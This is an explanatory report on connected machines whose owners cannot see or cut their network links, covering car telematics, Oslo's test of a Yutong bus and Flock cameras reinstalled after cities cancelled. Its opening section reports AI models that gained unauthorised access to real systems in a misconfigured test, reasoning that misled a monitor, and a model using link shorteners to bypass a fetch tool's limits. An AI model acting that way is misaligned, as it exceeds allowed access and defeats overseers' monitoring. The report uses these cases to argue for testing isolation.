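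Anthropic was testing Claude's cybersecurity skills in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

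Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic identified those in August and found a fourth incident among them, from January. So a leading AI company took about seven months to notice that this supposedly isolated system was online, even though it knew the tests were sensitive.

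Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic could search so widely because it had the records, which the owner of a robot with its own modem would lack.

Anthropic says that testing every path to the internet before the exercises began, and watching the logs as they ran, would have exposed the problem sooner. Both measures also apply to a robot in a warehouse. An instruction, contract or manual that says a machine is offline only describes what somebody intended, so somebody has to test the connection to find out whether it is.

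What a device reports about itself is also poor evidence. In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. Anthropic later tested a monitoring system on that reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident, because the reasoning misled the monitor too. An ordinary robot would be unlikely to argue about its surroundings, but a status screen that reads "offline" is also unreliable, because it shows what the software has recorded, which may be out of date or wrong.

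The models' conduct is much less applicable to AI devices. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a target and had removed the safeguards that its released products have, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute is not evidence about failed isolation, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

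In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company says had minimal real-world impact. In some of them, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it. This matters for firewall rules because a model pursuing a task may look for a way around a rule that blocks it, whereas software with a fixed routine tends to fail.

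Anthropic decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring could stop such behaviour, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). It had already cut access for some of the riskiest security tests. Anthropic could do this because it controlled the connections, but the owner of a robot with a built-in SIM may have no way to disconnect it.

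### How much of the risk comes from AI?

Most of this applies to any connected device, with or without AI. A simple tracker can report its position every minute in 20 bytes, or about 29 kilobytes a day, and a record of where somebody sleeps and works is as sensitive as many conversations. Printer makers have issued updates that made printers reject other companies' ink. John Deere's modules could immobilise a tractor without any trained model. Owners who worry only about devices labelled "AI" will overlook many others that contain modems.

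Most of the risk comes from a connection that the owner cannot see or block, which is a problem whatever software uses it. AI mainly makes the problem larger. A tracker needs to send very little data, and AI makes the same possible for speech and pictures, which used to need a fast link. AI also makes devices harder to inspect, since an engineer can often read a conventional program to see what it will do, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a large neural network. The physical danger depends more on the machine's weight and speed than on its software, although many of these machines could not move around among people without AI.

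Processing on the device can also protect privacy. If a speaker has to send sound to a server to understand it, the server receives the voices, the background noise and anything a guest says. A speaker that processes sound itself can send only the words, only the command "lights off", or nothing. A camera in a shop can report that 14 people are waiting without sending images of their faces. This is a large gain for someone mainly worried about a leak from the manufacturer's servers, because those servers never hold the recordings.

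How much privacy an owner gains from on-board AI depends on what the device does with the results. A count of 14 people and a list of 14 names both fit in a single packet, so she cannot tell from the volume of traffic which one a camera sent. She can be much surer of her privacy if the device works without a connection. A robot that recognises speech and plans its route on its own processor can keep cleaning after she blocks all its traffic, while one that relies on remote inference may stop working. She can block all the traffic only if the robot has no modem or she can turn the modem off.

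## What do cars send over built-in modems, and can the owner stop it?

Most new cars have a modem that the owner cannot easily turn off. General Motors introduced its OnStar service in 1996, and other carmakers followed. According to *Extracting Insights from Large-Scale Telematics Data for ITS Applications* (2025), a traffic engineering paper, over 90 percent of new vehicles sold in the United States now have a factory-installed telematics service. These vehicles transmit their location, speed, acceleration and other readings every few seconds.

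### The telematics unit

A car's cellular module sits inside its telematics unit, a small computer that also connects to the car's internal network. In most cars that network includes a CAN bus, a shared pair of wires on which the controllers for the engine, brakes, doors and lights broadcast short messages. A computer on the bus can read messages meant for other parts, so the telematics unit needs no sensors of its own to record that the driver braked hard with somebody in the back seat.

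A carmaker can also send data to the car through the modem to install software, unlock the doors or start the heating. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep Cherokee's mobile connection to interfere with its steering and brakes from miles away, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Many newer cars have a gateway that filters messages between the modem and the driving controls.

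The unit also makes emergency calls, which are the best reason for having it. When the airbags inflate, it calls an emergency centre, sends the car's position and opens a voice line, so it needs a microphone.

*Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) examined the cellular units in a 2024 Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck. Both contained a module from Quectel, the Chinese market leader. US limits on Chinese vehicle parts may change the supplier, but Tesla would still control the connection. Each car came with an eSIM for a commercial operator such as T-Mobile or AT&T. The car uses this eSIM instead of any card in its physical SIM slot unless somebody changes the setting with Tesla's diagnostic software, so an owner cannot take over the connection just by inserting her own SIM.

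### What privacy policies permit

For *What Are Cars Collecting?*, Moore, Yamagishi and colleagues read the US privacy policies of 17 large carmakers, 34 documents in all. The policies allow carmakers to collect location, biometric identifiers and sound from inside the car. Sixteen of the 17 companies share data with third parties. Moore and colleagues treat Tesla as the exception because it says it shares data only with "authorized" third parties, but this restricts little if Tesla decides who is authorized. Toyota says it shares only anonymous data.

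Passengers and other drivers get little protection. Seven carmakers, including Ford, Hyundai and Toyota, say they collect data about these people and leave it to the car's owner to inform them. Mozilla Foundation's *It's official* (2023), an earlier review of 25 brands, found that 19 say they can sell personal data.

These studies show what carmakers have reserved the right to do. A company's policy may list data that no car collects, because it also covers the company's website and dealers. Moore and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing each company's general policy with its policies for connected vehicles. They have not yet tested whether cars collect what the policies describe.

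A policy can also omit data that the car's software can use. *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (Gözübüyük, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of three unnamed carmakers with the software on their cars' central screens. One company's policies covered only 110 of the vehicle readings its software could use. The study gives this as 13 percent, but its total of 753 readings would make it nearly 15.

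### Measurements inside the car

Researchers can look for telemetry at several points between the sensor and the manufacturer's server. In *Connected Vehicles*, Quinlan, Zhao and Simpson (2022) at Oxford started with the telematics system from a 2014 vehicle, which they ran on a bench. Such systems work only if the parts around them have the same vehicle identification number (VIN), so the researchers connected theirs to an emulator of the rest of the car. They then had the system send its messages to a laptop.

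The messages covered 59 data points in 17 categories. Eleven data points concerned doors and windows, including how far each window was open, and seven concerned the use of the infotainment system. Others covered steering, braking, seat use, mileage and position. Quinlan and colleagues note that the speeds of the individual wheels, taken together, give the angle of a corner and the forces on the car as it turns. Combined with the pedal positions, these speeds describe how somebody drives.

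This is good evidence of what one manufacturer designed its system to report. But the emulator produced no real driving data, and the study did not measure what a car on the road sends to the manufacturer or how often. Quinlan and colleagues warn that other manufacturers may do things differently.

Gözübüyük and colleagues emulated three carmakers' versions of Android Automotive, Google's operating system for a car's central screen, and recorded the vehicle readings that each app used over five minutes. The first carmaker's apps used manufacturer-specific readings 6,333 times, compared with 254 for the second and 35 for the third. The first carmaker's software read the car's speed 20 to 25 times a second, and the second's about five times.

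Software can read a car's speed without sending it to the manufacturer. The researchers used a proxy to decrypt the traffic leaving the emulators, which an owner can seldom do on a real car. Much of the decrypted data was in a compact format that they could not interpret without the manufacturer's definitions of its fields. The text they could read raised no privacy concerns. Emulators have no telematics unit, so the test could not capture data that a real car's unit sends by itself.

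### Measurements on Wi-Fi

In *Digital Force Protection*, Campbell, Daher and Manoj (2024), three cadets at the US military academy at West Point, tried to record telemetry from a Ford Explorer, a Chrysler Pacifica, a Tesla Model 3 and a Subaru Solterra. They connected to each car's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, recorded the traffic and found no personal data going to the internet. The Subaru contacted a Google server, probably to fetch a routine file. When a car's hotspot was on, it broadcast a hardware address that someone nearby could use to recognise the car.

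The cadets would probably have got this result even if the cars were sending a lot of telemetry. A car's hotspot connects passengers' phones and laptops to the internet through the car's modem. The telematics unit already has a mobile connection, so it doesn't need to send its reports through the hotspot. Most of the packets the cadets recorded came from their own laptop.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that if the cars sent any private data, they probably did so over the cellular link. That inference is reasonable, but they did not measure the link and proposed a test with a base station as the next step. They also lost the recordings from the Chrysler and relied on their notes for that car. An earlier group of cadets had probably recorded the wrong network, since their recordings contained requests from the writing tool Grammarly.

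The newest measurements are from a much larger study by Northeastern University and Consumer Reports from autumn 2026. The researchers tested 21 recent vehicles from 19 brands and 30 companion phone apps, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Cars feeding data to tech companies* (2026). Consumer Reports says in *Your Car Is Sharing Data With Big Tech Companies, Study Finds* that cars send locations, VINs and other identifiers to large technology companies.

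James (2026), in *Study Finds Many New Cars Share Your Data With Third-Party Companies*, reports that 19 of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one third party. The radio station's article, labelled as AI-assisted, says that all of them did. James's figure is more specific and probably correct. Over half the vehicles contacted domains that specialise in advertising, tracking or analytics.

Twenty-eight of the 30 apps shared data with advertising or analytics companies, and seven sent identifying details such as names, VINs or precise locations. Honda responded by changing its HondaLink app to stop sending location data and asking the analytics company Amplitude to delete what it had collected. But the apps send data from the driver's phone, so these figures don't show what the car's modem sends.

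The vehicle figures also need careful interpretation. Contacting another company's server can be harmless, as the Subaru's request to Google probably was. But a test that records only Wi-Fi traffic will miss some of what a car sends. Bitsikas and colleagues found that their Teslas used Wi-Fi and the cellular link at the same time, so an owner who connects her car to her home Wi-Fi and checks the router's log may see only part of the car's traffic.

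### Measurements on the cellular link

To record a car's cellular traffic, researchers generally have to provide the mobile network themselves. Bitsikas and colleagues put each Tesla in a shielded tent that weakened radio signals by about 93 decibels, a factor of two billion, and ran their own small LTE network inside. The tent kept their equipment from disturbing the public network and the public network's signals from reaching the car.

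The paper shows how little an owner can see of a car's connection, but it doesn't catalogue the data Teslas send, because the researchers were studying the connection's security. Cars typically show only a rough connection status. The driver has no network settings and no equivalent of a phone's flight mode, and gets no alert when the car falls back to another connection. Tesla's service mode and diagnostic software reveal more, including whether a data session is active. The researchers chose Tesla mainly because it exposes more of this information than most carmakers, so owners of other cars can probably see less.

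### Evidence from the companies that receive the data

The clearest evidence of what cars transmit comes from the companies that receive the data. *Extracting Insights from Large-Scale Telematics Data for ITS Applications* reports that Wejo, which traded in car data until it collapsed in 2023, processed 17 billion data points a day from 12 million vehicles, or about 1,400 per vehicle. If each data point was one report and the cars reported every three seconds, that would be about 70 minutes of driving a day, which is plausible for an American car.

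In December 2024, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars in poorly protected cloud storage. For about 460,000 of them, the data included locations precise enough to reveal where the drivers lived and worked. The drivers learned how much data their cars had been sending only because someone found the files.

Mozilla Foundation's *Your driving data for the price of a gumball* describes a letter from two US senators to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. According to the letter, Hyundai enrolled every driver who activated the car's internet connection in a programme that shared data with Verisk, a data broker that sold driving scores to insurers. Hyundai received about 61 cents per car. Honda had a similar arrangement and received about 26 cents per car.

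Such data doesn't need a fast modem. If each report is 100 bytes, a car that sends one every three seconds produces 120 kilobytes in an hour's drive. Even an LTE-M modem could send that in about a second at its peak rate.

### One owner's attempt to remove the modem

In a May 2026 blog post, *Removing the Modem and GPS from my 2024 RAV4 Hybrid*, a Toyota owner described taking out the car's modem. The work took a few hours. The car still drove normally, but it lost over-the-air updates, Toyota's cloud services, the SOS button and automatic crash notification. The owner acknowledges that losing the last two makes the car less safe.

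The microphone also stopped working, because its wiring runs through the telematics unit. The post doesn't give Toyota's reason for this design, but it would make sense for emergency calls, which need a microphone that works even if the central screen has failed. A $90 part from another company bridged the gap in the wiring and restored the microphone for ordinary phone calls.

The author also had trouble with navigation after removing the modem. Apple's CarPlay, which displays phone apps on the car's screen, combines the phone's position with the car's, and the map sometimes showed the author, who is based in San Francisco, in the middle of Nevada. Owners of unmodified cars have reported the same bug, but removing the modem seemed to make it worse, so the author disconnected the car's GPS antenna too.

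Taking out the modem may not have stopped the car from sending data. Other owners had reported on a forum that the car sends its telemetry through a phone connected by Bluetooth, but not through one connected by USB cable. The author did not verify this and would have expected the car to need explicit permission, but decided to use only the cable. Phones usually record how much data they share with other devices, so an owner could check the claim by driving with Bluetooth on and then looking at that figure.

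The post's conclusion that "no telemetry leaves the car" is probably right as long as the author avoids Bluetooth, because the modem is no longer in the car. The dashboard also showed no connection and the SOS light was off, though those indicators alone would be weak evidence. The author points out that the car may still store data that a workshop could copy later.

This car was fairly easy to modify. The author expects carmakers to integrate modems more deeply, and the Oxford bench test gives some reason to think they could make removal harder. If a telematics system can be made to work only with matching parts around it, a manufacturer could also program other parts to work only with the telematics unit. US warranty law gives some protection to owners who remove a modem. According to the post, Toyota could refuse to cover faults related to the removal, but not an unrelated engine failure.

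### Privacy modes and opt-outs

Few owners will take their dashboards apart, so the settings that carmakers provide matter more. Some settings limit what the manufacturer does with the data it receives, but the car keeps sending as much as before. Others reduce what the car sends. Some Volkswagens, for example, have a "maximum privacy" setting that turns off online services except those the law requires.

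Moore and colleagues found that opting out often means disabling connected services altogether or asking the company to delete data. Some carmakers also require a vehicle reset or a call to customer service. Tesla lets drivers turn off some data sharing on the car's screen, but its privacy notice tells owners who want to stop all collection to ask the company to deactivate the car's connectivity. The notice warns that this may reduce the car's functionality, seriously damage it or stop it from working. In some of the Android systems that Gözübüyük and colleagues surveyed, a driver who refuses the privacy policy during set-up cannot use the infotainment system.

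Carmakers defend these limits on safety grounds. In an Associated Press article carried by Michigan Public (2023), a spokesman for their US trade group said it "has concerns" about letting customers opt out completely, though the group supported giving customers more control over how companies use the data for marketing. The safety argument is strong for crash notification but much weaker for routine location reports, because a telematics unit need not transmit anything until there is a crash. European rules already forbid the mandatory emergency call system from constantly tracking the car.

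The table compares what an owner can do.

| Measure | What it stops | What the owner may lose | How she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of data sharing | Some uses of the data by the manufacturer and others | Usually little | She has to trust the manufacturer |
| Privacy mode | The transmissions that the manufacturer has linked to the setting | Remote control, online maps and similar services | The car's screen, which reports only the setting |
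| Asking the manufacturer to deactivate the connection | Most or all cellular traffic, depending on the manufacturer | Connected services, over-the-air updates and possibly emergency calls | A loss of connected services, which is incomplete evidence |
| Connecting the phone by cable | Any telemetry sent through the phone over Bluetooth | Wireless calls and music | The phone's record of shared data |
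| Removing the telematics unit | All traffic over the built-in modem | Emergency calls, crash notification, updates and sometimes the microphone | The unit is no longer in the car |

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether cars stop transmitting in privacy mode. Researchers could use a shielded tent like the one Bitsikas and colleagues used to compare a car's cellular transmissions with the mode on and off, even if they could not decrypt them.

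### The case against General Motors

In January 2025, the FTC accused General Motors and OnStar of collecting and selling drivers' data without their informed consent. According to the complaint, the companies recorded some cars' precise locations as often as every three seconds. They also collected data on driving behaviour, such as hard braking and late-night trips, through a programme called Smart Driver. Consumer reporting agencies bought the data and used it in reports for insurers. Gözübüyük and colleagues report that dealerships enrolled buyers in the programme during the sale without clearly telling them, and that some drivers' premiums rose. GM ended the programme in 2024, after press reports about it.

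The FTC finalized its order in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Drivers can also ask for a copy of their data, have it deleted and opt out of location and driving data collection. If the car has the necessary technology, GM must let them turn off precise location collection.

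For a GM owner, this is a large improvement over searching through a privacy policy. But she still has to rely on GM's software to carry out her choice and on the FTC to detect a violation, because she can't observe the connection herself. The order binds only GM and OnStar, so other carmakers can treat it as a warning but don't have to offer the same controls.

### State laws and a bill in Congress

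Laws in New York and California are meant to protect survivors of domestic abuse from partners who track or control a car through an app. The Oxford researchers had noticed a related weakness in the system they tested. It could not tell users apart, and someone with access to a connected app might have been able to keep monitoring the car after it was sold.

The two laws took effect in May and July 2025, according to a lawyer's analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A survivor who can show that she legally possesses the car can ask the carmaker to end the abuser's access, and the carmaker has two business days to do so. New York allows penalties of up to $500 per violation, while the California law doesn't specify a penalty.

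Both laws also require changes inside the car. In New York, carmakers must provide a notice in the vehicle that shows when a connected service is enabled and explains how to disable it or change its settings, unless this is technologically impossible. This requirement began on 1 July 2026 for vehicles built before 2028 and begins on 1 January 2028 for later ones.

California goes further by requiring a control in the car that immediately disables remote access to the car's location. The control must be prominent, easy to use and work without an app, account or password. Only someone inside the car can turn the access back on, and the control must not send an alert to the account holder or manufacturer. This requirement has applied since 1 July 2026 to older cars that can receive the necessary software update, and will apply to cars built from 2028 onwards. From January 2028, the car must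 also notify the person inside when someone outside has accessed its location or a connected service.

The California control needs no login, so the car has little way to check whether the person using it is a survivor of abuse. In practice, the control could become the closest thing American drivers have to a legally required off switch. But it covers only access to the car's location, so a carmaker could comply and still receive other telemetry through the modem. *On the Road to Risk*, an analysis by the American privacy group EPIC, credits recent state laws and enforcement with starting to address the problem but finds major gaps in protection.

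The Auto Data Privacy and Autonomy Act, a bill in Congress, would require carmakers nationwide to get an owner's consent before they access or share data from her car, and to give her access to the data. The consent rule would extend some of the FTC's requirements for GM to other carmakers. The bill appears not to have passed. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

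## What happened when public bodies tried to inspect or switch off connected machines?

Public bodies should find it easier than car owners to regain control of a connected machine, because they have engineers, lawyers and purchasing power that few car owners can match. In 2025, Oslo's public transport company took one of its Chinese electric buses into a mountain to examine the bus's network connection. That year, American cities also began telling a supplier to switch off its street cameras, and some could not tell whether the supplier had done so.

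### A bus inside a mountain

Ruter runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus. About 300 of Norway's roughly 850 buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong run there, according to ScandAsia's *Norway reviews cybersecurity after hidden remote-access feature found in Chinese buses*. Ruter tested a Yutong bus at Franzefoss in Sandvika, outside Oslo, and called the experiment the "Lion Cage" test, Bus-News reports. A Newsday photograph shows the bus during the test on 14 August 2025.

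Ruter tested a brand-new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, and published its account in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. It wanted to find out whether the buses' cameras could send pictures to outsiders and whether a supplier could use its remote access to affect the bus.

The rock kept outside radio signals away from the buses. Testing a bus this way is a good way to find out what it contains and what its connection can reach. It can't show how Yutong had used the connection in normal service, because that would require recordings of the data the buses sent and received on the road.

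Ruter found that the cameras were not connected to the internet and concluded that there was no risk of the buses transmitting images or video. This finding doesn't cover other telemetry, such as the buses' position or battery state.

The Yutong bus had a Romanian SIM card that gave the manufacturer direct remote access for diagnostics and software updates. Yutong could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply through this connection. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

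Roaming SIMs are common, so a Romanian card is not suspicious in itself. But Ruter probably had no account with the mobile operator that would let it see or suspend the service.

Access to the power controls makes remote stopping plausible, but Ruter did not report that anyone stopped the bus remotely during the test, or that Yutong had ever stopped one in service. To demonstrate remote stopping, the testers would have had to send a command that cut the power, or install altered software that did so. The headline of the Associated Press's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) makes the finding sound more like a demonstration.

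The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely, so Ruter called it "not that interesting". *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, an article in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, objects that Ruter should have compared the Yutong with a modern European bus that has online functions. The article is openly sympathetic to Yutong and speculates about Ruter's motives, but this objection is sound. The two buses differed in age as well as origin, so the test cannot show that Chinese buses are more exposed than European ones of the same generation. The VDL does show that a city can run a fairly recent bus without remote updates.

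Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that lists Yutong as a customer. They reported the vulnerabilities to the platform's provider, which Ruter says has dealt with them. Ruter doesn't say whether an outsider could have used them to reach a bus in Oslo. If Yutong's buses do depend on that platform, their owners have to trust its provider as well as Yutong.

### Ruter's countermeasures and Yutong's reply

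Ruter learned that the bus would be easy to isolate. Its internal systems are only loosely connected to one another, and its critical functions connect to the outside world through a single route, so a firewall there could control all remote access to them. Ruter says it is developing firewalls that ensure local control. It is also introducing a delay on incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus.

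Ruter plans to set stricter security requirements for future purchases and is working with the authorities on national rules. It wants to act before the next generation of buses arrives, because it expects those buses to be more integrated and harder to secure. The experts it consulted said today's buses have about the same functionality as a car from 2016.

Ruter did not involve Yutong before, during or after the test, according to the magazine Nahverkehrspraxis. Yutong says Ruter communicated with it only on request, and very hesitantly. In two statements the magazine describes, Yutong says it stores vehicle data on an Amazon server in Frankfurt and processes or forwards the data only with the customer's full consent. It also says it notifies customers before each software update and goes ahead only after they confirm.

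Ruter describes the updates as "autonomous", which seems to conflict with Yutong's account. Both accounts could be right if Yutong's staff ask for permission but the bus would accept an update without it. The testers could have settled this by trying to install an update that Ruter had not approved, but Ruter doesn't report such an attempt.

Yutong also says that the driver alone controls the accelerator, steering and brakes, and that no external signal affects them. Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the buses remotely. Its concern was the battery and power supply, which Yutong's list leaves out, because a bus that loses power will stop even if nobody can control its brakes remotely.

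Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* that the results were "not as bad as I had feared". That seems fair, since the cameras were offline and the bus was easy to isolate.

### Did Ruter remove the SIM cards?

Yutong and its British importer, Pelican, say a worried customer can remove the SIM or cut the power to the telematics device, and the bus will still drive normally. That would be much easier than dismantling a dashboard, as the Toyota owner had to. Investigators in Norway agreed that removing the SIM would block remote deactivation but found that it would also disable other essential connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*.

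ScandAsia reports that Ruter has removed the SIM cards, but Ruter doesn't say so in its own account. Ruter planned to delay updates, which a bus without a connection wouldn't receive, so it seems to have wanted to keep the buses connected. It may have removed the card from the test bus, or from other buses until the firewall was ready. Without confirmation from Ruter, it would be a mistake to cite this as a case of an owner disconnecting its whole fleet.

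### The inquiries that followed

Norway's transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, told the broadcaster NRK that the government was assessing the risks of suppliers from countries outside Norway's security alliances. ScandAsia reports that Ruter considered attempted interference unlikely.

The Danish transport company Movia began reviewing the risks of hacking, espionage and remote deactivation. It told the Associated Press that the Danish authorities knew of no case of anyone deactivating a bus. It also cited Norwegian advisers who had presented the findings at a conference. They said that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. In their view, the problem affects all vehicles and devices with this kind of electronics, whatever country they come from.

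About 700 Yutong buses were running in Britain. The Department for Transport started an inquiry with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to heise online's *Investigation*. *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'* (Chapman, January 2026) reported that officials at both bodies thought China could shut buses down over the internet. However, according to benborges.xyz's *Hundreds of British buses have Chinese ‘kill switch’* (2026), a blog summary of the British reporting, government experts had no concrete evidence that anyone had used this function, or that anyone could control the buses through their main driving systems.

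Ruter described an update and diagnostic channel that also reaches the bus's power controls. The phrase "kill switch" suggests a part installed to stop the bus, but an owner who searched for one would find nothing. Misuse of the channel could still have the same consequences.

By February 2026 the case was being discussed in Singapore, where RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026) treated it as a national security question. The commentary dates the test to 5 November 2025, almost three months after the photograph, and says Ruter concluded that the buses posed a national security risk, though Ruter's own wording is milder. None of the follow-up inquiries appears to have published a test of its own, so the public evidence still comes almost entirely from the test of one new bus inside a mountain.

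### Who owns a Flock camera, and how does it connect?

The American company Flock Safety supplies street cameras that photograph passing vehicles and use AI to read their number plates. It has about 90,000 cameras, according to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*, and stores the results in a single database that police forces across the country can search. Police use the cameras to trace stolen cars and missing people. Some police chiefs still defend the technology in cities that ended their contracts.

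Flock markets its standard camera as needing no infrastructure from the customer. The camera sends its pictures over a mobile connection that Flock arranges, and often runs on a solar panel. Installation is quick because nobody has to lay a cable. City staff log in to Flock's website to see the results, and the camera never sends data through the city's network.

The cities in these cases rented their cameras. Plymouth's police chief, Eric Fadden, told Feder (2026) in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, "The cameras are the property of Flock." Flock's standard customer agreement also keeps ownership with the company and generally forbids customers to remove or reposition the hardware. Flock maintains and connects the cameras that a city operates under such a contract.

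In March 2026, the police accountability board in Berkeley, California, reviewed proposals that would have extended Flock's role beyond plate readers to fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones (Berkeley PAB, 2026). The board warned that one company would then operate the police department's entire active surveillance infrastructure.

### Cameras that kept recording

In August 2025, Evanston, Illinois, decided to end its contract with Flock after a state audit found that the company had given drivers' data to federal authorities in violation of state law. The city ordered the cameras switched off and told Flock to remove them. Flock later reinstalled cameras, and the city sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Ban the Cams' *Evanston orders Flock to remove reinstalled cameras* (2025).

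Ban the Cams, which campaigns against such cameras, also cites an analysis of Flock's public data portal suggesting that some cameras may never have stopped collecting data. If the analysis relied on totals for the previous 30 days, which such portals commonly show, some of the plates counted could have been recorded before the order. City workers eventually put plastic bags over the cameras so they couldn't photograph plates even if they were still on.

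In October 2025, officials in Eugene, Oregon, ordered Flock to turn off the city's 57 cameras. Weeks later, a resident, Ky Fireside, searched an online portal and saw that data was still coming in. Fireside alerted officials on 3 December. Police ended the contract two days later, and the city's police auditor began investigating at least one camera that had remained active.

The Record reports that online data on 8 December showed that cameras in Eugene had captured the plates of nearly 8,500 vehicles in the previous 30 days. That period began in early November, so the plates were captured after the October order. Spread over 57 cameras, 8,500 plates would be about five per camera per day, which is far too few for city streets. The total is much more consistent with one or a handful of cameras being on than with all 57.

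Eugene had no independent way to check the cameras. Fireside told The Record that the city could not control when the devices were on, because Flock's system lacked that function. The resident found the active camera through Flock's own data. If the portal had shown zero, the city would still have had to trust that figure.

### Cameras that technicians put back

The council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted unanimously on 20 October 2025 to stop using Flock's cameras. The city deactivated all 16 the next day, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day, and removed them. In late November, Flock's technicians installed two cameras without the city's knowledge.

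The City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) says the city learned of the new cameras when Flock told it about them. According to Cambridge Day, officials found out on 9 December, the day of a public meeting about the cameras. Flock's representative, Kevin Kane, told the meeting that nobody had accessed data from them. Cambridge ended the contract, calling the installation a "material breach of our trust and the agreement", and both cameras were removed.

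Something similar happened in Dayton, Minnesota (not Dayton, Ohio). The city council suspended its Flock camera programme on 25 August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock ignores Minnesota city’s orders not to reinstall AI surveillance cameras*. On 17 September, the police department learned that Flock had issued a maintenance work order. The next day, the city told Flock that the programme was on hold and not to complete any work orders.

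Flock put a camera back into service in Dayton although city officials had told it not to. After a report about the camera, city staff inspected other locations and found a second one. The city announced this on 29 September, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Flock Reinstalled Its Cameras After Another City Canceled Its Contract* (2026), and promised to have both cameras removed promptly. Hunter's *Flock cameras reinstalled in Dayton despite city officials telling them not to* (2026) covered the same events for a local television station.

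Plymouth, Minnesota, voted to stop using Flock on 22 September 2026. The next morning, the police suspended all their user accounts and notified the company, and they later sent a formal cancellation letter. Suspending the accounts stopped Plymouth's officers from searching the data, but it did not turn off the cameras. Fadden heard nothing from Flock's head office or lawyers for more than a week, so he had his staff disconnect the power cords. Feder checked two cameras and found them unplugged.

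On 4 November, a contractor was replacing one of the unplugged cameras. He said that Flock had hired him and that the old camera was "broken" (Feder, 2026, *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged*). The police didn't know about the work until Feder asked about it, and Fadden sent staff to the site. Feder doesn't say whether the replacement ever recorded any plates.

Feder has a personal stake in the story because Plymouth police wrongly stopped him and his wife in June after using Flock's cameras to track them for days. But the main facts don't depend on his opinion of Flock, because he quotes the police chief on the record and saw the replacement himself. Kelley (2026) independently reported the council's vote in *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*.

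Two other Minnesota cities avoided this problem by taking the cameras down. St. Paul removed its own, and in Crystal the police chief, Pete Underthun, personally removed the cameras and their poles. He was keeping the cameras in the police garage until Flock collected them. A technician can't reconnect cameras that a city has removed and stored, but the city may face a contract dispute afterwards.

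### Bags over the lenses

Verona, Wisconsin, took weeks to get rid of just three Flock cameras. After the council voted to stop using them, Flock told city employees not to take them down. Emails in 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* show that a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable the cameras remotely. One work order scheduled them for maintenance, although the city wanted them removed.

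The city covered the cameras with black plastic bags until Flock took them away. Verona's mayor, Luke Diaz, said he was "100% certain" that they had still been working after the contract ended. He may well have been right, but 404 Media's account includes no measurement to confirm this. The employee's doubt is more informative, because it suggests that even some of Flock's staff didn't know whether the cameras could be switched off remotely.

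Dayton, Ohio, suspended the use of its cameras in May 2026 after finding that outside organisations had run more than 7,000 searches related to immigration enforcement. The city then covered the cameras with bags, but accounts differ on why. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* says the police were unsure whether the cameras were still active, and that the city didn't seem to know whether it was allowed to remove them.

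Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* that city representatives told the *Dayton Daily News* all 72 fixed cameras had been inactive since the suspension. By this account, the trash bags were only there to reassure residents.

The city's statement is more specific, and the city may have found out more after the first reports. But it didn't explain in the statement how it knew that the cameras were inactive. If it had relied on Flock's word or on a screen on Flock's website, the city and the police could have been describing the same situation with different degrees of confidence. In either case, residents could see the bags for themselves but would have had to take the cameras' inactivity on trust.

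### Flock's explanations

Flock blames most of these incidents on paperwork and automation. In Cambridge, it said the technicians were completing a "preexisting work order", which the city agrees should have been cancelled. Cambridge Day mentions a similar "miscommunication" in Evanston. In Verona, Flock said the confusion arose because the city had chosen not to renew its contract rather than cancel it midway.

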